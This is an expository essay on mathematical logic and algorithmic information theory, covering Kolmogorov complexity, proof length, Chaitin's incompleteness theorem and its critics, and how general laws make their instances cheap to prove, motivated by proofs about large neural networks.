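# Statements rich in information that are cheap to prove, and what they imply for proofs about large neural networks

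## What does it mean for a statement to be rich in information but cheap to prove?

In mathematical logic, a statement can contain far more information than the axioms used to prove it and still have a proof of only a few steps, usually because it is an instance of a simple general law. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a text by the length of its shortest description, and the field of proof complexity studies how long proofs have to be. The difference between information and proof length also matters for proofs about large neural networks, since such a network consists mostly of a very long list of numbers.

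The standard example takes one line. Toss a fair coin 1,000 times, read the results as the binary digits of a number N, and write down

N + 1 = 1 + N

with all the digits of N in place. Almost certainly N has no description much shorter than its own digits, so the statement contains about 1,000 bits of information. Yet nobody has to look at the digits to see that it is true. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, used the example in 1992 to mark the limits of a principle he had proposed himself, as Salehi (2023) recounts in *Weighing Theories*.

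### The proof in full

A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules in which a machine can check every proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas. Each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last one is the theorem. Logicians use many proof formats, but *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) requires that, in each of them, an algorithm can decide whether a given text proves a given formula in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

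The theory for this example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has a symbol for zero and a symbol S for "the next number after", and two of its axioms fix what addition is:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

PA also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and S(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each formula that expresses a property (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Logicians specify such a family with a schema, which is a pattern with a placeholder. Each way of filling the placeholder produces a statement called an instance of the schema.

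We write 1 for S(0) and prove the law that x + 1 = 1 + x for every x. For x = 0, the second axiom turns 0 + S(0) into S(0 + 0), which is S(0) by the first, so 0 + 1 = 1. The first axiom also gives 1 + 0 = 1. Now suppose the law holds for some x. Then 1 + S(x) = S(1 + x) by the second axiom, and this equals S(x + 1) by the supposition. The axioms reduce both S(x + 1) and S(x) + 1 to S(S(x)), so the law holds for S(x) too. By induction, it holds for every number.

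The remaining step is to go from "every x" to N. The usual systems of logic have an axiom schema for this, which states that if a formula holds for every x, then it holds for t, where t is any expression that names a number. Replacing t with the digits of N and applying the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B" gives the last line, N + 1 = 1 + N. A fully formal version, with each use of the equality rules on its own line, is somewhat longer, but N appears only in the last two lines.

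In what follows, a general law is either a theorem about all objects of a kind or a schema whose instances are all theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Schema* (2004) illustrates the difference with the commutativity of addition. In the formula "x + y = y + x", the letters are variables of the theory's own language and range over numbers. In the corresponding schema, they are blanks to fill with numerals, and the schema is a recipe for producing sentences of arithmetic rather than a sentence of arithmetic itself. Some laws also have side conditions, which are premises to check for the particular object before the law applies, but "x + 1 = 1 + x" requires only that x be a number.

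### How much information is in the statement

The measure of information is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, presents it as a theory of decompression. Take any algorithm U that turns bit strings into bit strings, and count y as a description of x if U(y) = x. The complexity of x relative to U is the length of its shortest description. (Shen writes C for this quantity and keeps K for a variant in which programs must mark their own end. The two differ by a logarithmic amount at most, and nothing below depends on it.)

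A programming language is such a U, and the definition would be of little use if K depended heavily on which language one picked. It does not, for the following reason. Let V be a rival language, and let v be an interpreter for V written in U. Anyone who has a short V-program for x can put v in front of it and get a U-program for x. So

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|

where |v| is the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for every x. If each language can interpret the other, the two complexities therefore never differ by more than a constant.

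The constant can be large, though. Someone could wait for the coin tosses and then design a language with a one-letter command that prints N, and in that language N would have a complexity of a few bits. But an interpreter for that language has to contain N, so |v| is about 1,000 bits and the inequality still holds. When we say that a random N has a complexity of 1,000 bits, we assume the language was chosen before the coin tosses.

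A random N is almost certainly incompressible because there are too few short programs. There are 2^(n−c) − 1 bit strings shorter than n − c bits, and each of them, run as a program, outputs at most one string. So fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings of length n have a description shorter than n − c bits, a share of less than 2^-c. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) gives the bound in this form. With n = 1,000 and c = 20, the chance that the coin produces a number that some program compresses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

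The statement "N + 1 = 1 + N" has the same complexity as N, up to a constant. A few extra instructions turn a program that prints N into one that prints the statement, and a few others extract N from the statement.

### Steps and size

Whether a proof is short depends on whether one counts its lines or its symbols. Kurt Gödel, the first to study the lengths of proofs, counted steps, or lines, as Buss (2021) notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Much later work counts symbols. Pudlák calls this measure, the size of a proof, the most important one because it corresponds to computing time. The number of lines can never exceed the size. Bounding the size by the number of lines is much more difficult, according to Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, and harder still in a language with function symbols such as S and +, where a single line can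 contain a very large expression.

The example proof has the same number of steps for a thousand-bit N as for a trillion-bit N, because only its last two lines change. The number of symbols does grow, at a rate that depends on how numbers are written. In textbook PA, the numeral for N is a zero with N successor symbols attached. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (2016) points out that this is base one. A thousand-bit number would take roughly 10^300 symbols. Logicians who count symbols therefore build numerals by repeated doubling, so that a numeral's length grows in proportion to the number of binary digits. The proof still works with these numerals because the substitution axiom accepts any expression for a number.

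With such numerals, the proof is about twice as long as the statement when N is large. The statement contains N twice. The proof contains the statement twice, once inside the substitution axiom and once as the last line, so it contains N four times. The rest of the proof is the induction, whose size is fixed. The factor of two is an artefact of the proof format. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a proof system that permits abbreviations, so a huge numeral has to appear only once, in the definition of its abbreviation.

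No proof in the ordinary format can do better than the length of its theorem, because it has the theorem as its last line. The same holds for information. Shen proves that for every computable function f there is a constant c with K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c, since whoever can print x can print f(x) with a few more instructions. Let f be the function that takes a proof and returns its last line. Then

K(theorem) ≤ K(proof) + c

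and every proof of "N + 1 = 1 + N", however clever, contains about 1,000 bits of information. A theorem that is rich in information has no proof that is poor in it. "Cheap" must therefore mean something else: that the proof has few steps, or that it costs little beyond the price of writing the statement down.

### Where the information in the proof comes from

It seems obvious that the 1,000 bits in this proof come from N and that the reasoning adds almost nothing. A natural way to make this precise is conditional complexity, K(proof | theorem), the length of the shortest program that prints the proof when given the theorem as input. In this example it is a small constant, because the program contains the text of the induction, reads N from its input and fills in the last two lines.

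Unfortunately, the same is true of every theorem. Given any theorem, one short program can check all possible texts in order of length until it finds a proof. By this measure, even the proof of the hardest theorem adds almost no information to the theorem itself, because the measure ignores how long the search takes.

In *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, Krajíček (2021) uses a measure of information that takes running time into account. Each program is assigned its length plus the logarithm of its running time, and the information a theorem's proof requires is the lowest such value for any program that produces some proof of it from the theorem. Krajíček works with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but the definition makes sense for any proof system. If the information required is i, every search algorithm needs time of at least order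 2^i to find a proof, and a single algorithm always finds one in time 2^(O(i)).

One of his examples, similar to N + 1 = 1 + N, is "ρ or not ρ", where ρ is a long random formula. This statement is as complex as ρ, but in a suitable system it is its own proof. The proof's extra information is about the logarithm of the statement's length, which accounts for the time it takes to write it out. Similarly, the proof of N + 1 = 1 + N adds a fixed program plus the logarithm of the time it takes to copy N, so doubling the number of digits in N adds only about one bit.

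Other short proofs appear to be hard to find from the statement alone. Let h be a function that scrambles n-bit strings, gives different outputs for different inputs, and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist. Let b be a random string, and let a be the string that h sends to b. Krajíček considers a formula stating that any x with h(x) = b has the same answer as a for a certain yes-or-no property of strings. The formula gives the answer but does not mention a. One can prove it briefly by writing down a, checking that h(a) = b, concluding that x can only be a, and reading off the answer. But a method that quickly found proofs of such formulas would also quickly find the answer from b alone, by trying "yes" and "no" in turn. For a well-chosen property, this is as infeasible as reversing h. So the information these proofs require grows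 faster than the logarithm of n. The formula "N + 1 = 1 + N" also contains a random string and has a short proof, but one can write that proof straight from the statement.

### Short statements with long proofs

Conversely, a statement that contains little information can need a very long proof. If each whole number from 1 to 161 is given one of five colours, there will always be numbers a, b and c of the same colour with a + b = c (a and b may be equal). The numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured so that this doesn't happen. *Schur Number Five* (2017) settled the question after about a century, with a computer-generated proof of two petabytes. A formally verified program took a little more than 36 years of processor time to check the proof.

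This two-petabyte proof contains little information in Kolmogorov's sense, because it can be described by the program that generated it and the program's settings, which are tiny by comparison. A much shorter proof, perhaps a page long, may also exist. For some other statements, logicians have shown that any proof within a given theory must be long. Buss describes theorems by Harvey Friedman and Pudlák about sentences of the form "this theory has no proof of a contradiction with t symbols or fewer". A short formula can define a gigantic t. The sentence is then short and true, but it has no proof in the theory shorter than a fixed power of t.

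### The question for neural networks

A neural network is a program that computes its output from its input using a long list of numbers, the weights, which are set by training. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, at 16 bits each. A claim about what this particular model does, written out in full, contains the weights, so it is about two terabytes long. Its proof contains the claim, so by the inequality above, the proof has at least as much information as the weights, up to a constant. In that sense it cannot be simple. But the proof about N was also rich in information, and its reasoning did not use any of N's digits. Can a proof about a trillion weights copy them into its last lines in the same way, or does its reasoning have to be complicated too?

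## Can a theory prove statements with more information than its axioms?

A theory can prove statements with more information than its axioms. The axioms and rules of PA fit on a page, yet PA proves N + 1 = 1 + N even when N has a trillion random digits. Chaitin argued for years for a principle that implies the opposite, and versions of it still appear in print. He drew it from a correct theorem about what a theory can prove about complexity itself. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference between them determines which information in a theorem has to come from the axioms.

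### Chaitin's theorem

One can prove that a string has low complexity by running a short program that prints it. Proving high complexity is harder because one has to rule out every short program, including those that have not yet halted. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, Chaitin (1974) showed that for each consistent theory that can reason about computations, there is a constant c such that the theory cannot prove "K(w) > c" for any string w. All but finitely many strings have a complexity above c, so infinitely many true statements of this form are unprovable in the theory. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that every such theory leaves some arithmetical truths unproved.

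The proof uses an exhaustive proof search like the one in the previous section. Given a theory T and a number L, the program searches for a proof in T whose last line is "K(w) > L" for some string w, stops at the first one it finds, and prints w.

This program must contain a proof checker for T, the search instructions, and the number L. If the first two take up a bits, the whole program has about a + log L bits, since writing L takes about log L bits. L grows much faster than its logarithm, so we can choose an L larger than a + log L.

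Now suppose T proves "K(w) > L" for at least one w. Then the search ends and the program prints a string that, if the theorem is true, no program of L bits or fewer can print. But the search program has fewer than L bits, so the theorem is false. T can also verify the program's run step by step and so prove "K(w) ≤ L" for that string, which makes T inconsistent.

Chaitin modelled the argument on G. G. Berry's paradox about the least number that nobody can define in under a hundred characters. That phrase defines the number and is itself shorter than a hundred characters. Chaitin's version isn't paradoxical, because the search never ends if T is consistent.

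The search may also take longer than the age of the universe, but this doesn't matter because a program's length does not depend on its running time. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, identifies this independence as the key to the proof. He had the language model Claude write all the code for a machine-checked version in the proof assistant Agda. In that version, the theorem is a function that converts any proof of "K(w) > L" into a proof of 0 = 1.

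Chaitin showed that a theory with n bits of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above n plus a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC had a complexity of 5,000 bits, the great majority of 6,000-bit strings would have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any one of them. It could still prove that the great majority are this complex, since the counting argument of the previous section is easy to formalise.

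### The principle and its refutation

Chaitin thought the theorem was a case of something more general. In the 1974 paper, he wrote that in some circumstances one can reason that if a set of theorems constitutes t bits of information and the axioms contain fewer than t bits, then the theorems do not follow from the axioms. He put it more strongly in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), where he wanted to be able to say that nobody can derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from ten pounds of axioms. He later called this a heuristic principle. If it were true, it would explain incompleteness neatly, because some truths would contain more information than the axioms.

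Counting shows that a theory can prove statements with more information than its axioms. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so only finitely many statements have a complexity of n or less. PA has infinitely many theorems, so all but finitely many of them have a complexity above n. This holds for every n, including the complexity of PA's own axioms.

Salehi traces the criticism back to Michiel van Lambalgen, who wrote in 1989 that Chaitin's mathematics did not support his philosophical conclusions. Don Fallis published the counting argument in 1996. In 1998, Panu Raatikainen attributed the mistake to confusing the complexity of axioms as texts, when we mention them, with the complexity that a theorem asserts when we use it.

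As an example of Raatikainen's distinction, let w be a random string of a million bits. There are 63 programs of five bits or fewer, and in a reasonable programming language PA can settle what each of them does, so it can prove "K(w) > 5". The text of this theorem contains about a million bits of information because it includes w, but the claim is only that w contains more than five bits of information. Chaitin's theorem limits how large the number on the right-hand side can be in a theorem of PA, but not how much information the theorem's text can contain.

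Van Lambalgen also concluded that the complexity of axioms is a poor measure of their information. For example, suppose we add N + 1 = 1 + N to PA as an axiom, for a random thousand-bit N. The axioms become about 1,000 bits more complex, but the theory proves nothing new because PA already proves this equation. In *On Chaitin's theorems*, a mailing-list post that otherwise defends Chaitin's approach, Shipman (2001) similarly observed that some very strong theories seem to have much simpler axioms than much weaker ones.

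Chaitin conceded in 1992 that any axioms with infinitely many theorems must have theorems of arbitrarily high complexity, and he offered two replacements for the principle. The first is that one cannot both prove a theorem more complex than the axioms and know that one has done so. The second is that axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has a complexity substantially greater than N. Salehi quotes both and remarks that the second restates the incompleteness theorem and that the first follows from it.

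The first replacement is correct only if "know" means "prove within the theory". Someone who has tossed a coin a million times to get N can be practically certain that the statement N + 1 = 1 + N is more complex than the axioms of PA, although PA cannot prove that the statement is more complex.

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, note that Fallis and Raatikainen seem not to have known of the concession when they wrote. In 2025, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, in *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete*, still presented the refuted principle as Chaitin's theorem, saying that a theory proves no statement whose own complexity exceeds a certain constant. They argue that a theorem above this limit would have a proof longer than the limit, and they call this a contradiction, but a theory can have proofs that long. They also suggest that detailed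 facts about the microstates of black holes may be too complex for any algorithmic theory to derive. Chaitin's theorem would only prevent such a theory from proving that a particular microstate is complex.

### Subtracting the length

In 2005, Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the principle with a different measure. They subtract the length |x| of a statement from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − |x|

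The statement N + 1 = 1 + N gets longer as N does, so its δ stays below a fixed bound. This matches the intuition that these statements do not really become harder as N grows. Calude and Jürgensen proved that every sound theory of arithmetic has a bound that the δ of its theorems never exceeds. They concluded that the theory cannot prove any sentence whose δ is above the bound, and they gave "K(w) > n", for large n, as an example.

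Their proof, however, does not use provability. K here is the variant in which a program must mark its own end. For arbitrary strings the marking takes extra bits, so δ can be arbitrarily large. For formulas it takes almost no extra bits, as Grenet (2009) explains in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*. If an ungrammatical sequence such as "++" is put after a formula, a fixed program can read up to that marker, check that everything before it is a formula, and print it. A program for any formula therefore needs only the formula itself and a constant number of extra bits, so δ never exceeds that constant. Grenet notes that the bound holds for all well-formed formulas, including false and unprovable ones.

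Grenet did not mean this as a refutation. He corrected the definition, which rounded up the number of bits per letter when it should have rounded up the total, and then looked for other measures that would do the same job. He called a measure acceptable if it meets three conditions:

- each theory has a bound that its theorems do not exceed;
- the share of all strings of length n that fall under any fixed bound shrinks to zero as n grows;
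- a change in how one encodes formulas changes the measure by at most a constant.

Plain complexity fails the first condition, by the counting argument above. Complexity divided by length fails the second because it is bounded on all strings. δ meets all three conditions, but the first only because it is bounded on every formula. Grenet left open whether any acceptable measure is very different from δ.

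Salehi has a separate argument against the repair. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as "p and not p". Anything follows from a contradiction, so every theory proves "⊥ implies S", for every sentence S. This formula is longer than S by a fixed number m of symbols. A program that prints it also needs only a small change to print S alone, so K(S) ≤ K(⊥ implies S) + n for some fixed n. Together these give

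δ(⊥ implies S) ≥ (K(S) − n) − (|S| + m) = δ(S) − (m + n)

According to Salehi, m is 2 and n is 0 in most standard formalisms. Suppose every theorem of a theory has a δ of at most t, and let S be a sentence with δ(S) > t + m + n. Then "⊥ implies S" is a theorem with a δ above t, which contradicts the assumption.

Salehi takes the existence of such an S from Calude and Jürgensen's own results. But those results are about strings in general, and if Grenet is right, no formula of arithmetic is such an S. I don't think this makes the repair work. If δ is unbounded on sentences, then for any bound, some tautology exceeds it. If δ is bounded on sentences, the bound doesn't distinguish theorems from other sentences.

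Using δ to compare a theorem with its theory also has a simpler problem. If we take a theory with finitely many axioms and add another axiom that repeats "0 = 0" a million times, joined by "and", the axioms become millions of symbols longer but only a few dozen bits more complex. The theory's δ therefore falls far below zero, and even the theorem 0 = 0 has a higher δ than the theory.

### Weights that do satisfy the principle

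Salehi then asks what properties a weight must have if no theorem is to weigh more than the theory that proves it. Every theory proves all tautologies, and a contradiction proves every theory, so tautologies must have the lowest weight and contradictions the highest. If the weights are whole numbers, only finitely many values lie between these two, which rules out K and every other unbounded whole-number measure.

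Some weights do work. A trivial one gives every theory the same weight. Another starts from a fixed mathematical structure and gives a theory the weight 0 if all its axioms are true in that structure, and 1 otherwise. If T has weight 0 and U has weight 1, then T is true in the structure and U is not, so T does not prove U. Mathematicians have long used this method to show that a statement is unprovable by giving a counterexample. For instance, multiplication of invertible matrices satisfies the axioms of group theory but is not commutative, so commutativity does not follow from those axioms.

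A finer weight uses a list ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … of all sentences:

W(T) = the sum of 2^−n over all n for which T proves ψₙ

If T proves U, it also proves everything that U proves, so W(T) is at least W(U). Two theories have the same weight only if each proves the other. But the binary digits of W(T) record which sentences T proves, so computing W(T) requires already knowing what T proves. Salehi shows that, for first-order logic, no algorithm can compute any weight that satisfies the principle and gives equal values only to equivalent theories. Under such a weight, a sentence is a logical truth exactly when its negation weighs the same as a contradiction. An algorithm for the weight would therefore decide which sentences are logically true, which is impossible for first-order logic.

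This has little to do with information content. Under any weight that satisfies the principle, "0 = 0" weighs the same as "ρ or not ρ", even if ρ is a random formula of a trillion symbols. No sentence weighs more than "p and not p", which is very short.

### Facts that no general law covers

Chaitin's metaphor is accurate for some theorems. His own example is Ω, the halting probability. Ω is the probability that a program eventually halts if we generate it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, in a standard programming language whose programs mark their own end. Each program p that halts contributes 2^−|p| to Ω.

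The first n bits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find these programs, we can run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that have halted, until the sum reaches the number given by those n bits. Any program of at most n bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^−n to the sum and make the first n bits wrong. We can then list everything that programs of up to n bits print and choose a string that none of them prints. This string has a complexity above n, and we computed it from the first n bits of Ω, so those bits must have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant.

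A theory that proves what these bits are needs about n bits of axioms. Otherwise, a short program could search the theorems for the bits and print them. Calude and Jürgensen show that one can compute a limit on how many digits of Ω a given theory can determine, even if the digits are scattered through the expansion.

"The first thousand bits of Ω are w" and "N + 1 = 1 + N" can each contain about 1,000 bits of information, for a specific string w and number N. Proving the first takes about 1,000 bits of axioms, while proving the second takes no axioms beyond those of PA. The first takes more because it is true for only one of the 2^1000 possible strings, and the axioms have to determine which one, whereas the second is true for every number.

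The search program turns this into an inequality. Let φ be a schema with one blank, and suppose T proves φ(x) for exactly M strings x. To print one of these strings, a program can list the theorems of T, keep those that fit φ, and stop at the right one, which it identifies by a number below M. So, up to small terms,

K(x) ≤ K(T) + K(φ) + log M

where K(T) is the length of the shortest program that lists the theorems of T. For thousand-bit numbers N and the schema "N + 1 = 1 + N", log M is about 1,000 and the inequality is no restriction at all. For the bits of Ω, log M is zero. It is also zero for the first thousand bits of π, but a short program computes those, so their complexity is low and PA can prove what they are. The axioms have to pay only when a statement singles out an object and no short program can find that object.

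*The Halting Probability Omega* similarly treats a scientific theory as a program for computing facts, which is worth having only if it is much smaller than the facts it computes. The bits of Ω have no such theory.

### Complexity statements as axioms

Chaitin's theorem also suggests an easy way to obtain new axioms. We can toss a coin n times, call the resulting string x, and add the statement "K(x) ≥ n − 1000" to PA. The chance that this statement is false is below 2^−1000, and for large n, PA alone cannot prove it. Bienvenu and colleagues studied what is gained by adding such axioms.

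They allow a proof to take random steps. If PA proves that a property holds for all but a small share δ of the members of a finite set, one may pick a member at random and assume that it has the property, with an error probability of δ. This δ is unrelated to the measure above. If the error probabilities along every line of proof add up to at most ε, the probability of ending up with a false statement is also at most ε.

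Adding random axioms to PA proves nothing new of interest. If a random proof strategy reaches some fixed statement with a probability greater than ε, PA already proves that statement. In the simplest case, there is one random step. Suppose that more than a fraction δ of the possible random axioms would each imply the statement. PA proves that at most a fraction δ of them are false, so at least one of those that imply the statement is true, and the statement follows. The random axioms themselves are new theorems, but nobody had a reason to want those particular ones.

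The proof that PA needs instead goes through all the cases and can be exponentially longer. Bienvenu and colleagues give evidence that this is sometimes unavoidable. If one could always replace a random strategy with an ordinary proof that is at most polynomially longer, the problem classes NP and PSPACE would be equal. NP contains the problems whose positive answers have short certificates that one can check quickly, PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger. The strategies in their argument compare polynomials. Different polynomials of low degree over a large finite field agree at few points, so if two polynomials agree at a random point, one can assume that they agree everywhere. Random axioms may therefore make proofs much shorter even though they add no theorems of interest.

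The situation is very different if someone who knows the truth selects the axioms. With all true statements of the form "K(x) > n" added, PA proves every true statement that a computer check succeeds for all numbers, such as one saying that some program never halts. A single axiom is enough for the statements that concern programs of up to about n bits. Let r be the first string of length n, in alphabetical order, with a complexity of at least n, and add "K(r) ≥ n". Every earlier string of length n has a description shorter than n bits, so if we run all programs shorter than n bits for long enough, we eventually find a description for each of those strings. Let B be the time this takes. If a program a little shorter than n bits halted later than B, we could compute r from fewer than n bits by running all the short programs until that program halts and then taking the first string of length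 n for which we had found no short description. This would contradict the axiom, so every program of that size that is still running at time B will run forever. PA can carry out this argument once it has the axiom.

For most other strings of length n, the corresponding axiom is almost useless. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, for any statement PA cannot prove, one can choose all but a fraction 2^−c of the strings at every length n and add the axiom "K(x) ≥ n − c" for every chosen string x, and the statement remains unprovable. "K(r) ≥ n" contains about as much information as a similar axiom about a random string, but that amount does not determine what either axiom proves.

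## How does a general law make its instances cheap?

A general law makes its instances easy to prove because the reasoning is about an arbitrary object, and the particular object is substituted only at the end. For N + 1 = 1 + N, the last step is just to copy N into two lines. Other laws hold only for objects that meet some condition, and how hard an instance is to prove then depends mostly on how hard that condition is to check.

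### Arbitrary objects

Logicians call the step from "every x" to N universal instantiation. It is allowed only if the "for every" governs the whole line. The Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for FOL*, a textbook chapter on first-order logic, shows in symbols what goes wrong otherwise. In words, "if every number is even, then 3 is even" is true, but replacing "every number" with 2 gives "if 2 is even, then 3 is even", which is false.

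The reverse rule, universal generalisation, lets us prove laws. Suppose we have proved something about t, and t does not occur in any premise of the proof. We may then replace every t in the conclusion with a variable and put "for every" in front. Here t is a parameter, a symbol for an arbitrary object that the proof assumes nothing special about. Mathematicians use this rule when they write "let n be a natural number", prove something about n, and conclude that it holds for all natural numbers.

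For example, let c be a number. The second addition axiom gives c + S(S(0)) = S(c + S(0)). Applying it again gives S(S(c + 0)), which equals S(S(c)) by the first axiom. Because c does not appear in the axioms, these three steps prove that x + 2 = S(S(x)) for every x, without induction.

The University of Hong Kong's tutorial *Derivations 2* shows that both parts of the restriction are necessary by giving an error that each prevents. The first is to infer "everything is F" from "a is F" when "a is F" is itself a premise. PA has an axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number. If we could treat 0 as a parameter here, we could conclude that no number is the successor of any number, although 1 is the successor of 0. The second is to replace only some occurrences of a. "If a is F, then a is F" needs no premises, but replacing only the second a gives "for every x, if a is F, then x is F". If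 a is 2 and F is "even", this means that all numbers are even if 2 is.

George Berkeley discussed the same condition in 1710, long before it was a formal rule. John Locke had written that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, Berkeley denied that anyone could have such an idea and asked how a proof could then cover all triangles. He answered that a geometer can draw a right-angled triangle with two equal sides and prove that its angles add up to two right angles. The proof covers every other triangle because the right angle, the equal sides and their length don't appear in it. Berkeley's test and the modern rule both depend only on the text of the proof, so a machine can apply the rule by searching the premises for a symbol.

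One could also prove the instance without the law by repeating the law's proof with N in place of the parameter c. This takes about as many steps but many more symbols, because N appears wherever c did. If the proof mentions c 2,000 times and N has a trillion digits, the repeated proof contains 2,000 trillion digits. Instantiating the law once requires only four copies of N, or four trillion digits, for an equation that contains N twice.

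### Filling in a schema

"A or not A" is a schema in which A can be any formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* proves it in ten lines. Suppose "A or not A" is false. If A were true, "A or not A" would be true, which contradicts the supposition, so A is false. But then "not A" is true, which makes "A or not A" true. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so its negation holds, and removing the double negation gives "A or not A".

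None of these lines depends on what is inside A. If A is a random formula with 100 variables, the proof still has ten lines. A truth table over those variables has a row for each way of making them true or false, or 2^100 (about 10^30) in total. Each row would require working out the value of A, even though "A or not A" is true whatever that value is. A table that treats A as a single letter needs only two rows.

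The ten lines contain 38 copies of A when the premises of each line are written out, as they are in the encyclopedia, while the theorem contains two. The proof is therefore about 19 times as long as the statement, however long A is. The law about numbers required less repetition, because PA can state "for every x" in one line and instantiate it. Propositional logic has no way to state "for every formula", so each new formula requires its own ten lines. Some proof systems avoid this with a substitution rule, which lets one prove "p or not p" for a single letter p and then replace p with any formula.

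A schema also requires an exact match. "(p and q) or not (q and p)" is always true, but it is not an instance of "A or not A", because the two halves contain different formulas. To derive it from the schema, one first has to prove that "p and q" is equivalent to "q and p". Even for an actual instance, whoever checks the proof has to compare the two copies of A symbol by symbol, which is a small, easy check on the particular formula.

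### Laws with side conditions

Many laws have the form "if x meets condition C, then x has property P". To prove P for a particular object with such a law, one proves the law, writes down the object and shows that it meets C:

cost of an instance = cost of the law + cost of writing the object + cost of checking the side condition

The three terms can be lengths in steps or in symbols, as long as all three use the same unit. In a formal proof, the third term is usually the length of a trace, a step-by-step record of a computation in which the axioms justify each step. Some proofs about neural networks also divide into these three parts, with the weights as the object.

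The first term, for the law itself, is counted only once. Divided among m instances, its share per instance approaches zero as m grows. The other two terms are counted again for every object. The formula assumes the law is already known, and finding a law from its instances is a separate problem.

A general law is useful only if its side condition is much easier to check than the property is to prove directly. The law "if x has P, then x has P" is trivial to prove, but checking its side condition means proving that x has P.

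Casting out nines, an old method for catching errors in arithmetic, is such a law. Suppose we want to prove that a times b is not c, where a and b have 1,000 digits each and c has 2,000. The direct way is to multiply a by b. Schoolbook multiplication pairs every digit of a with every digit of b, which takes 1,000,000 digit products plus the additions.

The alternative uses remainders after division by 9. Since 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of 9, a digit d in any position contributes d to the remainder. A number therefore has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. Remainders also respect multiplication. If a = 9p + r and b = 9q + s, then

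ab = 9(9pq + ps + qr) + rs

so ab has the same remainder as rs. The law is that if rs and c have different remainders, then ab is not c.

With small numbers, take 1,234 × 5,678 and the wrong answer 7,006,752. The digits of 1,234 add up to 10, which has the remainder 1, and those of 5,678 add up to 26, which has the remainder 8. Their product must therefore have the remainder 8. The digits of 7,006,752 add up to 27, which has the remainder 0, so the answer is wrong. For the large numbers, the check goes through 4,000 digits once, with about 4,000 digit additions and a single multiplication of two small remainders. This is about 250 times fewer operations than schoolbook multiplication. With a million digits in each factor, the ratio would be 250,000. (Faster multiplication methods exist, and they make the difference much smaller.)

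Whether the law is worth proving can depend on the number of instances. Suppose its formal proof takes 10,000 steps, and count each digit operation as one step. For thousand-digit factors, using the law saves at least that many steps on the first instance. For ten-digit factors, it reduces each check from 100 steps to about 40, so it takes about 167 instances to save 10,000 steps.

The law can never prove that an answer is correct, and it does not rule out every wrong answer. One wrong c in nine has the right remainder, so the side condition is not met even though "a times b is not c" is true. In the small example, the correct product is 7,006,652. Swapping two of its digits to get 7,006,562 leaves the digit sum unchanged, so the check does not detect the error.

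More remainders make the check stronger. The remainder after division by 11 is almost as easy to compute, by adding and subtracting the digits alternately, and only one wrong c in 99 passes both tests. Enough divisors can prove equality. Both ab and c are below 10^2000, so if they have the same remainder for each of a set of different primes whose product is above 10^2000, they are the same number. But this requires more than 600 primes, and at 4,000 steps for each prime, the proof takes more than 2.4 million steps, which is more than multiplying takes. The remainder law took few steps because it proved only that two numbers differ, and one mismatched remainder is enough to prove that.

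### Theorems from the type of a program

In programming, a type check can serve as the side condition for a theorem about what a program does. A function's type specifies what kind of data it takes and returns. A function that reverses lists can have the type "list of X to list of X, for every type X", since reversing works the same way for numbers, letters or anything else. Functions that work for every type are called polymorphic.

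In *Theorems for free!*, Wadler (1989) derives a theorem about such a function from its type alone. For the type above, let r be the function and let a be any function from one type to another. The theorem states that applying a to every element of a list and then applying r gives the same result as applying r first and then a to every element.

Suppose r reverses lists and a replaces each letter with its numerical code. Reversing "a, b, c" and then taking codes gives 99, 98, 97, and so does taking the codes first. The theorem doesn't apply to a function that keeps only the odd numbers in a list, because its type, "list of integers to list of integers", is too specific. For this function, the order can change the result. If we start with 1, 2, 3, keeping the odd numbers and then adding one to each gives 2, 4, but adding one first and then keeping the odd numbers gives 3.

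The reason is that r has no operations it could use on elements of an unknown type. It can drop, repeat and reorder them, but it cannot look at them. Wadler makes this precise by treating types as relations, following a theorem by John Reynolds:

- Choose any relation between the elements of two types. Two lists are related if they have the same length and the elements in each position are related.
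- Two functions are related if they turn related inputs into related outputs.
- Two polymorphic functions are related if this holds for every choice of the relation.

The general law, called parametricity, is that every program in the language is related to itself under the relation for its type. Wadler proves it by induction on the typing rules. Each of the few rules covers one way of building a program from smaller parts, and he shows for each that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. The theorem about lists comes from choosing the relation "a turns x into y". Two lists are then related if applying a to every element of the first gives the second. Since r is related to itself, it turns any two lists related in this way into two lists that are also related in this way, which is the theorem.

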